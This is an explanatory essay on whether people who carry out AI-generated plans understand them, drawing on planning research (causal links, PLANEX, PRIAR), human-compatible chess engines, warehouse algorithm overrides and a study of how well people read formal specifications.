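# Human Understanding of AI-Generated Plans: Why It Matters in Execution, and Whether Interpretability or Team Design Improves It

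## What does it take to understand a plan?

In artificial intelligence, a plan is an ordered set of actions meant to achieve a goal from a starting situation. Planning programs are among the oldest in the field, and they now propose new routes for aircraft, task sequences for robots, and candidate plans (called "courses of action") for military commanders. A person usually approves the plan, carries it out, supervises the machine that does so, or takes over when the machine stops. An *operator* is a person in any of these roles.

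An operator may know how to perform every step in a plan without knowing what a step is for, what it relies on or what would make it fail. *Causal reconstruction* is the ability to state these things. Researchers in automated planning developed fairly precise terms for it, at first for use in their programs rather than by people.

### Causal links and threats

A goal is a condition that should hold at the end of the plan. An action's preconditions are the facts that must hold before anyone can perform it, and its effects are the facts it makes true or false. For example, driving a van from a depot to a clinic has the precondition that the van is at the depot. Its effects are that the van is at the clinic and no longer at the depot.

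Suppose that a clinic needs a batch of vaccine in its refrigerator by noon, with the refrigerator running. At eight in the morning the vaccine is in a cold store at a depot an hour's drive away. A van carrying a generator stands at the same depot, and the clinic has mains power. A planning program returns four steps:

1. Drive the generator van to the clinic.
2. Connect the clinic's refrigerator to the generator.
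3. Drive the vaccine to the clinic in a cool box.
4. Put the vaccine in the refrigerator.

The opening step looks like a mistake to the clinic's manager, who can see that the lights are on. But the program's data include a notice from the electricity company that the power will be off from 10:30 until mid-afternoon. The four steps don't mention the outage.

A causal link is the fact that one step of a plan brings about a condition that a later step or the goal needs. Polyak and Tate, in *Rationale in Planning*, a review of how planning programs record reasons, write the link as a triple: the step that produces the condition, the condition itself, and the step that has it as a prerequisite. If step A achieves condition p for step B, the triple is (A, p, B). Planning programs usually add two dummy steps, a "start" whose effects are the facts of the starting situation and an "end" whose preconditions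 are the goals. Every condition then has a producer and a consumer, as in the main links of the vaccine plan:

| Produced by | Condition | Needed by | What would break the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The generator van is at the depot | Step 1 | Another team takes the van |
| Step 1 | The generator is at the clinic | Step 2 | The van leaves again before anyone connects the generator |
| Step 2 | The refrigerator has power | Step 4 and the goal | The fuel runs out, or someone plugs the refrigerator back into the wall |
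| Start | The vaccine is at the depot | Step 3 | The depot sends the batch elsewhere |
| Step 3 | The vaccine is at the clinic | Step 4 | The courier takes the box on to another clinic |
| Step 4 | The vaccine is in the refrigerator | The goal | Someone takes it out to make room |

A step C is a threat to the link (A, p, B) if C makes p false and the plan's order allows C to fall between A and B. Textbook planning assumes that only the planner's own actions change the world, so the program's model has to represent a power cut as a step that nobody performs or can move.

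Most people would write a plan that leaves out the generator. That plan relies on the mains to power the refrigerator from the start until noon, but the electricity will be cut at 10:30. A planning program has two standard ways to protect a link. It can move the threatening step before the step that supplies the condition (A) or after the step that needs it (B). Neither is possible here, because the electricity company has fixed the time of the cut and the goal requires power at noon. Delivering the vaccine by ten o'clock would not help, because the refrigerator would still need power at noon. The program therefore has to find another source of power, such as the generator.

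Someone who has only the four steps cannot tell whether the generator is essential or left over from another day's plan. They may conclude from the numbering that the van must leave before the vaccine does, although step 3 can come before, between or after steps 1 and 2, as long as everything is ready for step 4. They also cannot tell that a generator borrowed from the shop next door would work as a substitute, but a second van without a generator would not.

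The table still doesn't answer the manager's question. It shows that the generator powers the refrigerator, but at eight in the morning the wall socket does too. Links show what a step is for, but the manager also needs to know the threat, which explains why an easier way of getting the same condition would fail. Causal reconstruction requires both, and the people at the clinic would have to rely on it if the van broke down on the road.

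### Origins in robot planning

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, wanted a record of this kind because robots slip, sensors err and doors turn out to be locked. At the Stanford Research Institute, a program named STRIPS made plans for a mobile robot and another, PLANEX, supervised their execution. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) had already described a first version of PLANEX that carried out only the part of a plan needed to finish the task. According to the 1972 paper, such a monitor must be able to determine at every step whether the plan so far has produced the expected results, which part still needs doing, and whether that part can begin in the present state of the world. A bare sequence of actions does not contain this information, so the stored plan has to show the role of each step, including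 which of its effects are important, which are side effects, and why the plan needs the important ones.

Their format was the triangle table. Each step has a column, which lists the facts the step makes true and then, row by row, those still true after each later step. Each step also has a row, in which the facts its preconditions use are marked. An extra column on the left holds facts from the starting situation. For each point in the plan, one block of the table contains a set of marked facts, the *kernel*. If they are all true, the rest of the plan will work. PLANEX checks the kernels from the end of the plan backwards and resumes at the latest point whose kernel is true, so it skips steps that have become unnecessary and repeats steps that have failed. If no kernel is true, it calls STRIPS to make a new plan.

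In the vaccine plan, the kernel just before step 4 is that the vaccine is at the clinic and the refrigerator has power that will last. If a neighbour has lent a generator and the courier has come early, so that both conditions are true at nine o'clock, only step 4 remains. Fikes and colleagues give a similar example, which is hypothetical because their robot could not close windows. The robot is to push a box under a window, climb onto it and close the window, but it finds another box already there. PLANEX detects that this box serves the same purpose and continues the plan.

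A triangle table describes steps in a fixed sequence. Later planners left the order open wherever it did not matter. One of them, Tate's NONLIN, also recorded the points in the plan where each condition was achieved. *Systematic Nonlinear Planning* (McAllester and Rosenblatt, 1991) turned a version of Tate's procedure into a simple algorithm that is sound (any plan it returns will work), complete (it will find a plan if there is one) and systematic (it never examines the same partial plan twice). A planner of this family takes a condition not yet linked to a step that produces it, finds or adds such a step, records the causal link, and checks for threats. It stops when every condition has a link and no step can threaten any link. The steps can then run in any order that the recorded constraints permit.

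Kambhampati and Hendler (1992), in *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse*, put the links to work in repairing plans. They recall a film in which the founder of the institute's AI laboratory, wearing a sinister cloak, moves the boxes while the robot is in the middle of a plan, and PLANEX recovers. But PLANEX could only restart a stored plan from some suitable step. It could not alter the plan's insides. Their own system, PRIAR, keeps with each plan a "validation structure", which they describe as an explanation of the plan's correctness. Each validation ties an effect of one step to a condition of another, and three things can be wrong with the whole:

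- A validation is *missing* when nothing in the plan supports some condition or goal. If the clinic also asks for syringes, no step provides them.
- A validation is *failing* when its producer no longer supplies the condition or something undoes the condition too early. A plan that relied on the mains would have acquired a failing validation the moment the company announced the cut.
- A validation is *unnecessary* when no chain leads from it to a goal. If the nurses decide to give every dose straight from the cool box, the goal no longer involves the refrigerator, and the generator has no purpose.

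PRIAR removes tasks that have become unnecessary, adds new ones where support is missing or failing, and leaves the rest of the plan alone. On block-stacking problems, this reduced the computation needed for planning by as much as one to two orders of magnitude compared with replanning from scratch. PRIAR is a program with a complete model of a toy world, so this result doesn't show how much people would gain from the same knowledge. But I think the logic applies to anyone who has to salvage a plan, because knowing the links lets them see which parts still work.

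*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026), a review of robots that explain their own behaviour, still lists causal links among the representations from which researchers generate explanations of plans. There is also some evidence that people give reasons of this kind without prompting. Polyak and Tate cite a study by Gross and colleagues in which two people made a plan together over a microphone. They named goals and subgoals, stated relevant facts, pointed out problems in each other's proposals and asked for clarification, and never conveyed the plan simply as a set of actions. Receiving a finished plan from a machine may be different from building one together.

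### Three things an operator may lack

"I don't understand this plan" can mean several things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The operator may not know why the plan works in the world. The clinic manager has this problem, and knowing the plan's links and threats would solve it. The explanation concerns electricity, vans and vaccine, and would be the same whoever had made the plan.

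The operator may also not know why the machine chose the plan. Perhaps the vaccine could have gone to a second clinic that has its own backup generator, and the program chose the van because its scoring gives staff hours a lot of weight. The manager could know about the power cut without knowing this. Polyak and Tate similarly divide the rationale of a plan into causality, dependencies (which parts of the plan rest on which earlier choices) and decisions (the alternatives that the planner considered and its criteria for choosing among them). They say planning research had given decisions the least attention. In their worked example, a simple planner has several open issues and chooses which to handle next only by their place in the queue. A machine's true reason for a choice can therefore be no help in judging whether the plan will succeed.

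Marfil and colleagues classify the questions people ask robots. The basic question is "What are you going to do?", and "how?" and "why?" build on it. A robot can answer these from its plan and its current knowledge of the situation. "Why did you do this instead of that?" is harder because the robot has to work out what would have happened if it had acted differently. "What if the state were different?" is also harder, but it is about the world, and answering it doesn't require an account of the robot's preferences.

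Finally, the operator may lack the skill to continue the plan. A driver who has read the notice about the power cut and understands why the generator matters may still not know how to start it. It is also common for people to have the skill without knowing the purpose, as when an electrician connects the refrigerator correctly without being told what it will hold.

How much is missing depends on the person as well as the plan. A manager who has seen the electricity company's notice needs no explanation, but a courier from another town does. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) start from this dependence in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*. They observe that a physician explains a diagnosis more technically to colleagues than to the patient. They treat explanation as model reconciliation, which means bringing the person's picture of the machine's goals and capabilities closer to the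 truth.

### Telling comprehension from confidence

Comprehension, as the word is used here, is understanding that shows in performance. Four tasks can bring it out:

- *Judge*: say whether the plan will reach its goal, and accept or reject it accordingly.
- *Predict*: say what the machine will do next, or what will follow if some fact changes, for instance if the electricity company moves the cut to Thursday.
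- *Repair*: change the plan so that it works again after a condition has failed.
- *Continue*: take over part of the way through and finish.

Judging, repairing and continuing a plan are not equally demanding tests of understanding. A guess will often get a yes-or-no judgement right, and a person can judge quite well from the program's track record without knowing what any step is for. Repairing a plan by luck is harder, because most changes to a broken plan will not fix it. Continuing a plan takes both understanding and skill, so it is impossible to tell from a poor result alone which of them the operator lacked.

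Judgement can at least be scored cleanly, by counting separately how often people use advice when it is right and how often they reject it when it is wrong. Both counts are necessary, because somebody who accepts everything will have a perfect score for correct use. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by an expert committee in the United States, reports an experiment by Mercado and colleagues that scored people's use of a software agent's advice in this way. Adding the agent's reasoning to the display raised correct use by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding information about uncertainty on top of that raised correct use by only 2%, and correct rejection by 14%. The second result shows why judgement is the weakest of the four tests, because an estimate of uncertainty can help a person reject bad advice without telling them what is wrong with it.

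Ratings of trust or satisfaction do not measure whether people understand a plan. The National Academies cite studies in which explanations carried a risk of over-reliance even when they gave people no meaningful new information. The committee explains how this can happen with Lee and See's model of trust, in which trust has several sources. People trust what makes them feel safe. They also trust what fits a familiar pattern, so they may trust a system that talks like a pilot as they would trust a pilot, whatever it says. A high rating could come from any of the sources, but only the one the model calls analytic depends on understanding the reasoning behind a conclusion. Operators need *calibrated trust*, which means trusting a plan when it is sound and distrusting it when it is not. A trust questionnaire cannot measure this unless someone also checks which plans were sound.

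### Two proposals for closing the gaps

*Interpretability research* studies a model's internal computations to find out what the model represents and why it acts as it does. Planners like PRIAR hardly need it, since they store their links in a form that a person can read. Deep learning systems do not store information in such a readable form, and the National Academies describe the techniques behind them as hard for people to understand and for machines to inspect. If a learned model had made the vaccine plan, interpretability researchers would look inside it for a representation of the power cut and test whether that representation led the model to include the van.

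Their findings would still have to reach the operator as a *plan explanation*, which is information about why a plan works or why the machine chose it over another. The National Academies distinguish explanations, which give the reasons for a past action, from displays, which show what a system is doing in real time. The committee thinks operators under time pressure will decide mainly from the display, and explanations will mostly help them understand the system better in the future.

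*Team design* means deciding which parts of planning, checking and execution people do and which machines do, when they do them, and what interface and training they use. The model can stay the same. For the vaccine delivery, the program might be required to ask the clinic about local conditions before it plans, so that the manager can report the power cut. One person might be responsible for the generator from the depot until it is connected, and practise starting it beforehand.

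## Why would a plan fail because the people carrying it out do not understand it?

A lack of understanding causes a plan to fail only if an operator who knew what the steps were for would have acted differently and reached the goal. This can happen in at least four ways: an operator may repair the plan wrongly after a disturbance, take over in a situation they cannot continue from, skip an instruction that looks pointless, or make a change that clashes with someone else's. Many plans fail for other reasons, such as errors in the program's data or changes in conditions so great that no plan would work.

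### Repairing the wrong thing

Suppose the generator van in the vaccine plan breaks down at 8:30, halfway to the clinic, and nobody can reach the planning program. Someone at the clinic has to decide what to do about steps 1 and 2.

One operator has only the list of four steps. The lights are on and the refrigerator is running, so the operator drops the generator as redundant and goes ahead with the rest. (In Kambhampati and Hendler's terms for plan repair, the operator has mistaken a failing validation for an unnecessary one.) The courier arrives before ten and puts the vaccine in a cold refrigerator. At 10:30 the power goes off. The operator still has time to find a generator before noon, but doesn't know that the cut will last until mid-afternoon, and waits for the power to come back.

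Another operator knows that step 2 is meant to keep the refrigerator running at noon, when the mains will not power it. After the van breaks down, this operator looks for another power source, such as the generator at the shop next door. Even if the owner can't bring it over until 11:30, the plan can still work, as long as the courier keeps the vaccine in the cool box until the refrigerator is cold again. The van's generator may also be worth fetching, since only the engine has failed.

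Knowing only half of this would not help much. An operator who knows what the generator is for but has not heard about the power cut makes the same mistake as the first operator, and can give a reason for it.

The wrong repair is also hard to catch, because at ten o'clock the clinic that has dropped the generator from its plan seems further ahead than one whose staff are still carrying one across the car park.

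### Taking over where only an expert could continue

A plan can fail at a handover even when every earlier step has gone well. The driver may deliver the generator to the clinic and leave before the manager finds that nobody there can start it. These people would have done better to take the vaccine to a clinic with its own backup power, even if the program scored that plan lower.

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) reports that chess players routinely take moves recommended by an engine (a chess-playing program) and then find that they cannot follow them up.

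Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimates how hard following up can be. Engines score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. In Barthelemy's model, the chance that a player finds the best move depends on Δ, the gap in score between the best move and the second best, and on Δ₀, roughly the smallest gap the player can detect:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

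The chance of finding a whole line of play is the product of these chances, one for each half-move (a move by one side). Barthelemy sets Δ₀ at 100 centipawns for beginners and 10 for experts. If a line has eight half-moves and the best move is always half a pawn (50 centipawns) better than the alternative, an expert has about a 95% chance of finding all of it and a beginner about 2%. This shows how quickly small difficulties multiply, but the formula is harsh, because someone who plays a move half a pawn worse than the best has usually not lost the game. Barthelemy also did not test it on people following an engine's advice.

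Hamade and colleagues tested this by putting a strong chess engine and a much weaker one on the same side and checking whether the strongest moves were still the best ones to play. The strong engine was Leela, an open-source program built on the method of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. The weak one was Maia, which McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). Maia has a similar neural network to Leela's, but it learned from games between people and predicts the move that a person of a given skill would make, without searching ahead. Most of the experiments used a Maia trained on players rated 1100, who are at about the 20th percentile on the website Lichess.

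The engines played two shared games:

- In *tag team*, each side has a strong player (the senior) and a weak one (the junior). Before every move, a fair coin decides which of them will make it. They cannot consult each other. The senior therefore has to choose moves knowing that the junior may have to play next.
- In *hand and brain*, the strong player (the brain) names a type of piece, such as a knight. The weak player (the hand) then decides which knight to move and where. People play this version too, and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that, as the brain, he often chooses a worse move because it suits his partner better.

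Hamade and colleagues built three agents to replace Leela as the strong partner. Each takes account of the weak partner in a different way.

The *tree agent* adds Monte Carlo tree search to Maia. The search explores possible continuations, spending more effort on the promising ones, and uses Maia's own predictions of what the players will do and who will win. The tree agent never uses a strong engine, so in effect it looks for moves that turn out well if everyone plays like an 1100-rated person.

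The *expector agent* looks two half-moves ahead. In tag team, the next two coin tosses have four possible results. The agent considers only five candidate moves, to save computing time. For each one, it simulates all four results using models of the other three players, and a strong engine estimates the chance of winning from the resulting positions. The agent plays the move with the highest average. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves the hand is likely to make with each type of piece.

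The *attuned agent* is Leela with further training. Hamade and colleagues generated 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia and used most of them to adjust Leela's network so that its evaluation of a position would account for Maia's interventions. They made one version for each type of game.

In the shared games, each agent and a Maia played against Leela and another Maia. The score is the *win share*, which is wins plus half the draws, divided by the number of games. Two equal teams would each score 50%.

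| Strong partner | Tag team, against Leela's team | Hand and brain, against Leela's team | Ordinary chess, alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | about 56% | 14.0% (tag-team version) |
| Attuned | 55.0% | about 55% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three agents beat Leela in both shared games, although Leela easily beats them at ordinary chess. In the last row, a second Maia in the senior role loses badly, so the agents' success can't be explained just by their being weak and playing like Maia.

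The expector gives up a little strength to get its result. In tag team, its moves lower its side's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's moves. But its junior's moves lower that chance by only 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for the junior on Leela's side.

Some of that difference comes from making trouble for the weak player on the other team, and a plan for delivering vaccine has no equivalent. Hamade and colleagues separated the two effects with two variants of the expector. One looked only at the opponents' next move, so it could set traps but not help its partner. The other assumed that the strong opponent would always reply, so it could gain only by helping its partner. The trapping variant scored 62.5%. The helping variant, which is the relevant one for handovers, scored 57.0%, well below 66.5%.

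The hand-and-brain results are even weaker evidence. The tree agent won the most, but its hand played slightly worse moves than the hand would have chosen alone. The advantage seems to have come from the opponents' mistakes. After the tree agent steered its hand to a better move with a different piece, the opponents lost an average of 4.8 points on their next move, compared with 3.8 after Leela did the same.

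The choice of partner also matters. When Hamade and colleagues gave the tree agent a Maia trained on 1900-rated players instead of the 1100 version it was built for, its tag-team score fell to 41.5%. The expector scored 44% with a weakened copy of Stockfish, a conventional engine, that played about as well as the 1100 Maia but in a very different style. With imitations of 23 individual players, the expector's median score was higher, at 53.3%, and it clearly beat Leela's team with 18 of them. So an operator may get stuck in a position that an equally able one could continue from.

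Based on this set-up, Hamade and colleagues call a strong agent's move interpretable exactly when a weaker player who then takes over can continue well from it. Leaving explanations out of the definition makes sense because in chess there may be no short explanation of why a move is best, only a vast number of variations. The definition also gives a score that anyone can check.

Win share, however, counts some things as interpretable that most people would not. A player may recapture a piece because it is the obvious move, without knowing why the partner offered the exchange. Another may understand what a sacrifice is for but miscalculate the attack that has to follow. Win share therefore cannot separate skill from understanding. The junior in tag team is also an extreme case, because Maia responds only to the board and has no access to the senior's intentions. After ten moves or so, a person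 might work out what their partner was trying to do.

It is unclear how well Maia represents people. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) found that the Maia models predicted 51.6% of the moves people made. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) describes the newer Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human moves. Maia-3 gets about 62% right for players rated 2500 and over. That may be enough to imitate a crowd of players, but it is weaker evidence of how a particular person would react to a baffling move by a partner.

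### Tests with human players

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, tested the follow-up problem on people. They trained a model on 256 million positions from Lichess to predict what a player of a given rating would do and how the game would then turn out. Their method, Valuemax, uses these predictions to pick the move that is best if a person of that rating plays the rest of the game, whereas Stockfish picks the move that is best if perfect play follows.

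Twenty players recruited through chess clubs played 600 games in total. Each game began just after a move chosen by Stockfish, Valuemax or the original human player. The participant then played on, in a fast game against an engine imitating a human opponent. Participants rated under 2000 won significantly more often after Valuemax's move than after Stockfish's, by more than 35 percentage points in the lowest-rated group. There was no difference for the strongest players.

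This is the best direct evidence that a stronger move can leave a person worse off. But Narayanan and colleagues used only positions where their model predicted that Valuemax would do at least 20 points better, because otherwise they would have needed tens of thousands of games to detect a difference. In simulated games from randomly chosen positions, Valuemax's advantage over Stockfish was a little over 2 points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 for players rated 2400. So the strongest move is usually also a good one to give a person. The participants also had no choice about the move, so the experiment did not test whether they would have accepted it.

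In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 people played hand and brain with a Maia partner set to a rating of 1500. The participants could choose their role on every turn. They mostly kept the one they had, and the moves after a switch tended to be worse. Changing roles may disrupt a player's thinking, or players may switch when the position is already difficult. The study did not use the three partner-aware agents, so it doesn't show whether those agents would help a human playing the hand.

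### Skipping an instruction that looks pointless

A driver who arrives with the generator and sees the clinic's lights on may turn round and go home. Nothing has broken down, so the driver has no reason to tell anyone, and everyone else carries on as if the generator were there.

Examples of workers overriding a machine's instructions are easier to find than evidence that they do so because they misunderstand them. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known field experiment, which took place in the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. An algorithm told packers which items to put in which box, and in what order, so as to use as little box space as possible. Packers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages. A set of slides summarising the study, *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making*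 (Imdahl, 2023), reports that about three quarters of the switches were to a larger box and that packing time rose by about 50%.

Sun and colleagues then trained a model to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and adjusted the algorithm's instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or to Alibaba's original one. Among the packages that the new algorithm targeted, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, an article from a co-author's business school, puts the possible savings at more than $2.6 million a year.

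Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of departure from an algorithm's instructions. In an "information deviation", the worker uses information that the algorithm lacks to find a better solution. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, give the example of workers who could sometimes use a smaller box than the algorithm prescribed, because it didn't account for items that fold or compress. In a "complexity deviation", the worker is unwilling or unable to carry out the instruction exactly, or uses their own discretion. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report the hypothesis that workers took larger boxes to save effort.

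Better local knowledge therefore explains some of the overrides, but probably a minority, since most of the switches were to larger boxes and made packing slower. Not knowing what a step is for doesn't seem to explain many of them either, because a packer who takes a larger box knows what the smaller one was for. The closest thing to a failure of understanding is being unable to find an arrangement that makes everything fit, which is more like the beginner's trouble with an engine's line of play than the driver's mistake about the generator. The experiment can't settle this, because switching rates and packing times don't measure what the workers understood. It does show that a planner can reduce departures from the plan by asking for something people are more likely to do, without first teaching them anything.

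Overriding software has had similarly mixed results in other workplaces. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha in which merchants overrode a tool's recommendations 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. Yet the overrides increased profits on products whose sales were still growing, where the tool had little history to learn from. Imdahl describes a case in which planners reviewed a system's recommended orders and 47% of their adjustments were improvements. People may also dislike being told what to do by software. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), which draws on reporting by Business Insider, managers at Amazon have been overriding, disabling or dodging a program that moves workers around the building.

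Whatever the motive, a few departures can do more harm than ignoring the machine altogether. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove this with a simple model. At each decision, a person follows the machine's plan with probability θ and otherwise does what they have always done. In one example, the old practice earns a total return of 0.5 and the machine's plan, followed to the letter, earns 0.55. The machine's plan begins by taking the person into a situation that their old practice avoided. There, the machine's next instruction leads to a good outcome and the person's habit leads to a bad one. They suggest a doctor and a newly introduced treatment as an illustration. With their parameters, the return works out as

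0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95)

Someone who follows half of the instructions gets 0.275, far worse than either plan. Someone who follows nine out of ten gets 0.455, still worse than having no machine. The recommendation helps only if the person follows it more than 95% of the time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also show that, at any level of adherence above zero but short of perfect, recommending the optimal plan can leave people worse off than their old practice by an arbitrarily large amount, depending on the problem.

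The result depends on where the person's habit leads. In a second version of the example, it leads to a better outcome than anything in the machine's plan, as with the packer who knows that the coat will fold, and following half of the instructions then earns 0.775. People in the model may depart from the plan for reasons other than misunderstanding, but the model helps explain why partial misunderstanding can be so harmful. If a doctor rejects a whole recommendation because it is baffling, the patient misses only the improvement. The patient is in more danger if the doctor follows the first instruction but drops the second because it doesn't make sense.

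### Separate repairs that clash

When several people carry out a plan, each may make a sensible repair and the combination may still fail. Suppose the van has broken down and both the clinic's manager and the courier know about the power cut. The manager borrows the shop's generator to run the refrigerator. The courier remembers that a second clinic has backup power and takes the vaccine there. Either repair might have been acceptable on its own, but together they leave the first clinic with a running refrigerator and no vaccine.

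The manager's repair still relies on step 3 to bring the vaccine to the clinic, and the courier's change threatens that causal link. A planning program of the kind McAllester and Rosenblatt described would have checked each new step against every link in the plan, but two people who adapt it separately check only the links they know about.

A phone call would have prevented this. Understanding the plan helps mainly because people then know whom to call. A courier who knows that step 4 needs the vaccine at the clinic also knows that a change of destination affects the manager. A little understanding may be worse here than none, because two operators who had no idea what the steps were for might have stopped and asked for instructions.

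The tag-team game is similar in structure because two players act for the same side without consulting each other. But Hamade and colleagues measured how much each player's moves hurt their side, not how often one player disrupted the other's plan. The case for this mechanism rests more on the logic of plans than on any of these experiments.

### When obedience is enough

These problems arise only when something goes wrong. If the van arrives and the driver, the courier and the manager all follow their instructions, the vaccine will be in a running refrigerator at noon, even if nobody at the clinic ever learns the reasons for those instructions.

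Obedience can work in more situations if the plan also covers breakdowns. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet work with what mathematicians call a policy, which gives an action for every possible state of the world. Someone with a complete policy always knows what to do next without needing to know why. But policies get long quickly. The vaccine plan has six main links, and if the condition for each can either hold or fail, someone would have to write instructions for 64 combinations. Even then, the instructions would omit anything missing from the program's model. Alibaba's algorithm, for example, had no instruction for clothes that fold because it did not take folding into account.

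A machine that stays in contact avoids most of this problem, because it can make a new plan when something goes wrong. Narayanan and colleagues found signs of this in simulated games in which the machine could step in repeatedly. Valuemax, which chooses moves that suit a human follow-up, did better than Stockfish when interventions were rare and worse when they were frequent. Its advantage held only until the machine intervened on about 5% of moves for players rated 2400, and about half of moves for players rated 800. The person's ability to make the next moves matters little if the machine will make most of them itself.

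People can also do well with a machine that helps at every step but leaves them the final choice. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 participants play a game about containing wildfires. Their system used an AI agent to narrow the list of possible actions, and the player chose from what remained. Players with this help did about 30% better than players without it, and over 2% better than the AI agent alone. These results don't show whether players could have carried on successfully after losing the system, which is what matters at a handover.

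To replan, the machine must find out what has happened. PLANEX, the program that supervised the Stanford robot, compared the state of the world with a stored list of the facts that the rest of the plan needed. A planning program with no sensors in the clinic depends on the staff to report changes. They will probably report that the van has broken down, but they are much less likely to report that someone has plugged the refrigerator back into the wall unless they know that this breaks the plan. An operator may be able to let the machine repair the plan, but still has to know which facts to report.

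Missing comprehension therefore causes a plan to fail when four conditions hold together:

- The operator has to make a choice that the plan doesn't settle, or is free to depart from a choice that it does settle.
- Neither the machine nor anyone else who knows the plan can correct that choice in time.
- An operator who understood the plan would choose differently, and would have the skill and the means to act on the choice. Knowing about the power cut is no use if there isn't another generator within reach.
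- The wrong choice does damage that nobody can undo before the deadline. If the first operator had rung the electricity company at 10:35, there would still have been time to go to the shop next door.

A rough formula shows how these combine. Let *d* be the chance that such a choice comes up, and *u* the chance that no correct answer arrives in time. Let *s₁* be the chance of still reaching the goal with understanding, and *s₀* the chance without it. Then the extra risk of failure from not understanding the plan is about

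*d* × *u* × (*s₁* − *s₀*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the van breaks down on one trip in fifty and that the program can't be reached half of those times. An operator who knows the links saves the delivery eight times in ten, and one who doesn't saves it twice in ten. Not knowing the links then loses an extra 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.6 of deliveries, or six in a thousand, which is so few that a clinic could go for years without noticing that its staff don't understand their plans.

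The first two factors can also depend on whether people understand the plan. The driver who turns round on seeing the lights creates a new disturbance, which raises *d*. Staff who don't know what to report leave the program with out-of-date information, which raises *u*. The estimate of six in a thousand assumes that staff follow every instruction and report every problem.

The same formula helps explain why the chess games and the warehouse look so different. In tag team, all of the factors are large because the coin gives the weaker player about half of the moves, the partners cannot talk, and one bad move can lose the game. In the warehouse, packers depart from the algorithm every day, but *s₁* and *s₀* are almost equal because a customer whose order comes in too large a box still gets the order.

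## How well can people judge whether a machine's plan will work?

An operator who spots a flaw in a plan before it starts doesn't have to repair it during execution. Researchers have tested whether people can do this by showing them a mix of sound and flawed plans and asking them to accept or reject each one. The scores mean little unless they are compared with what people would score by guessing and by approving every plan unread.

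### Rules for a game of capture the flag

Some robots make their own plans instead of following a fixed list of steps. Their designers give them a *formal specification*, a set of conditions in logical notation that every plan must meet. Software can prove things about a specification, and researchers often claim that people can read it too. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested that claim on 62 people in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, using specifications written in signal temporal logic (STL).

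Two operators do most of the work in this notation. G means that a condition holds throughout an interval, and F means that it holds at some moment within the interval. With time in minutes from eight o'clock, somebody at the clinic might write:

F[0, 240] (vaccine in refrigerator ∧ refrigerator has power)

In words, the specification requires the vaccine to be in the refrigerator, and the refrigerator to have power, at some moment between eight and noon. Although this sounds like the clinic's goal, the specification is invalid because it allows a plan that fails. A plan that relies on the mains meets the condition at ten o'clock but has failed by noon. The interval should have been [240, 240], which is noon.

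Published formulas are usually harder to read. Siu and colleagues quote this one as a simple case:

(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃), where φ₁ = G[470, 491] (z < 1.69), φ₂ = G[473, 490] (v ≥ 3.31) and φ₃ = F[473, 491] (y < 10.54)

If z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, then v must stay at or above 3.31 from 473 to 490. Otherwise, y must drop below 10.54 at some point between 473 and 491.

In the experiment, each question showed a grid with the starting positions for a game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's movements. To win, blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. Participants chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, no plan can meet it, or some plan meets it but loses. They did practice questions with feedback, then answered 30 questions drawn at random from a set of 60, and earned money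 for each correct answer. Half of the specifications in the set were valid.

Participants scored 45% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. This is higher than the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, but lower than the roughly 50% they would have scored by answering "valid" every time.

Unfamiliar symbols don't seem to have been the main obstacle. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The length of the specification made no significant difference either, but Siu told MIT News (2023) that none was longer than a paragraph, "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

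Participants judged specifications valid more often than invalid, even when the specifications let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Similarly, a clinic manager who pictures the vaccine going into a cold refrigerator at ten o'clock has found a plan that works, and may not look for one that fails.

Participants who rated themselves as more familiar with formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such specifications, scored only slightly higher (a rank correlation of 0.28). The 13 who rated themselves as familiar were very confident whether they were right or wrong. The others were only slightly more confident when they were right. A supervisor therefore couldn't have used either group's confidence to decide which approvals to check again.

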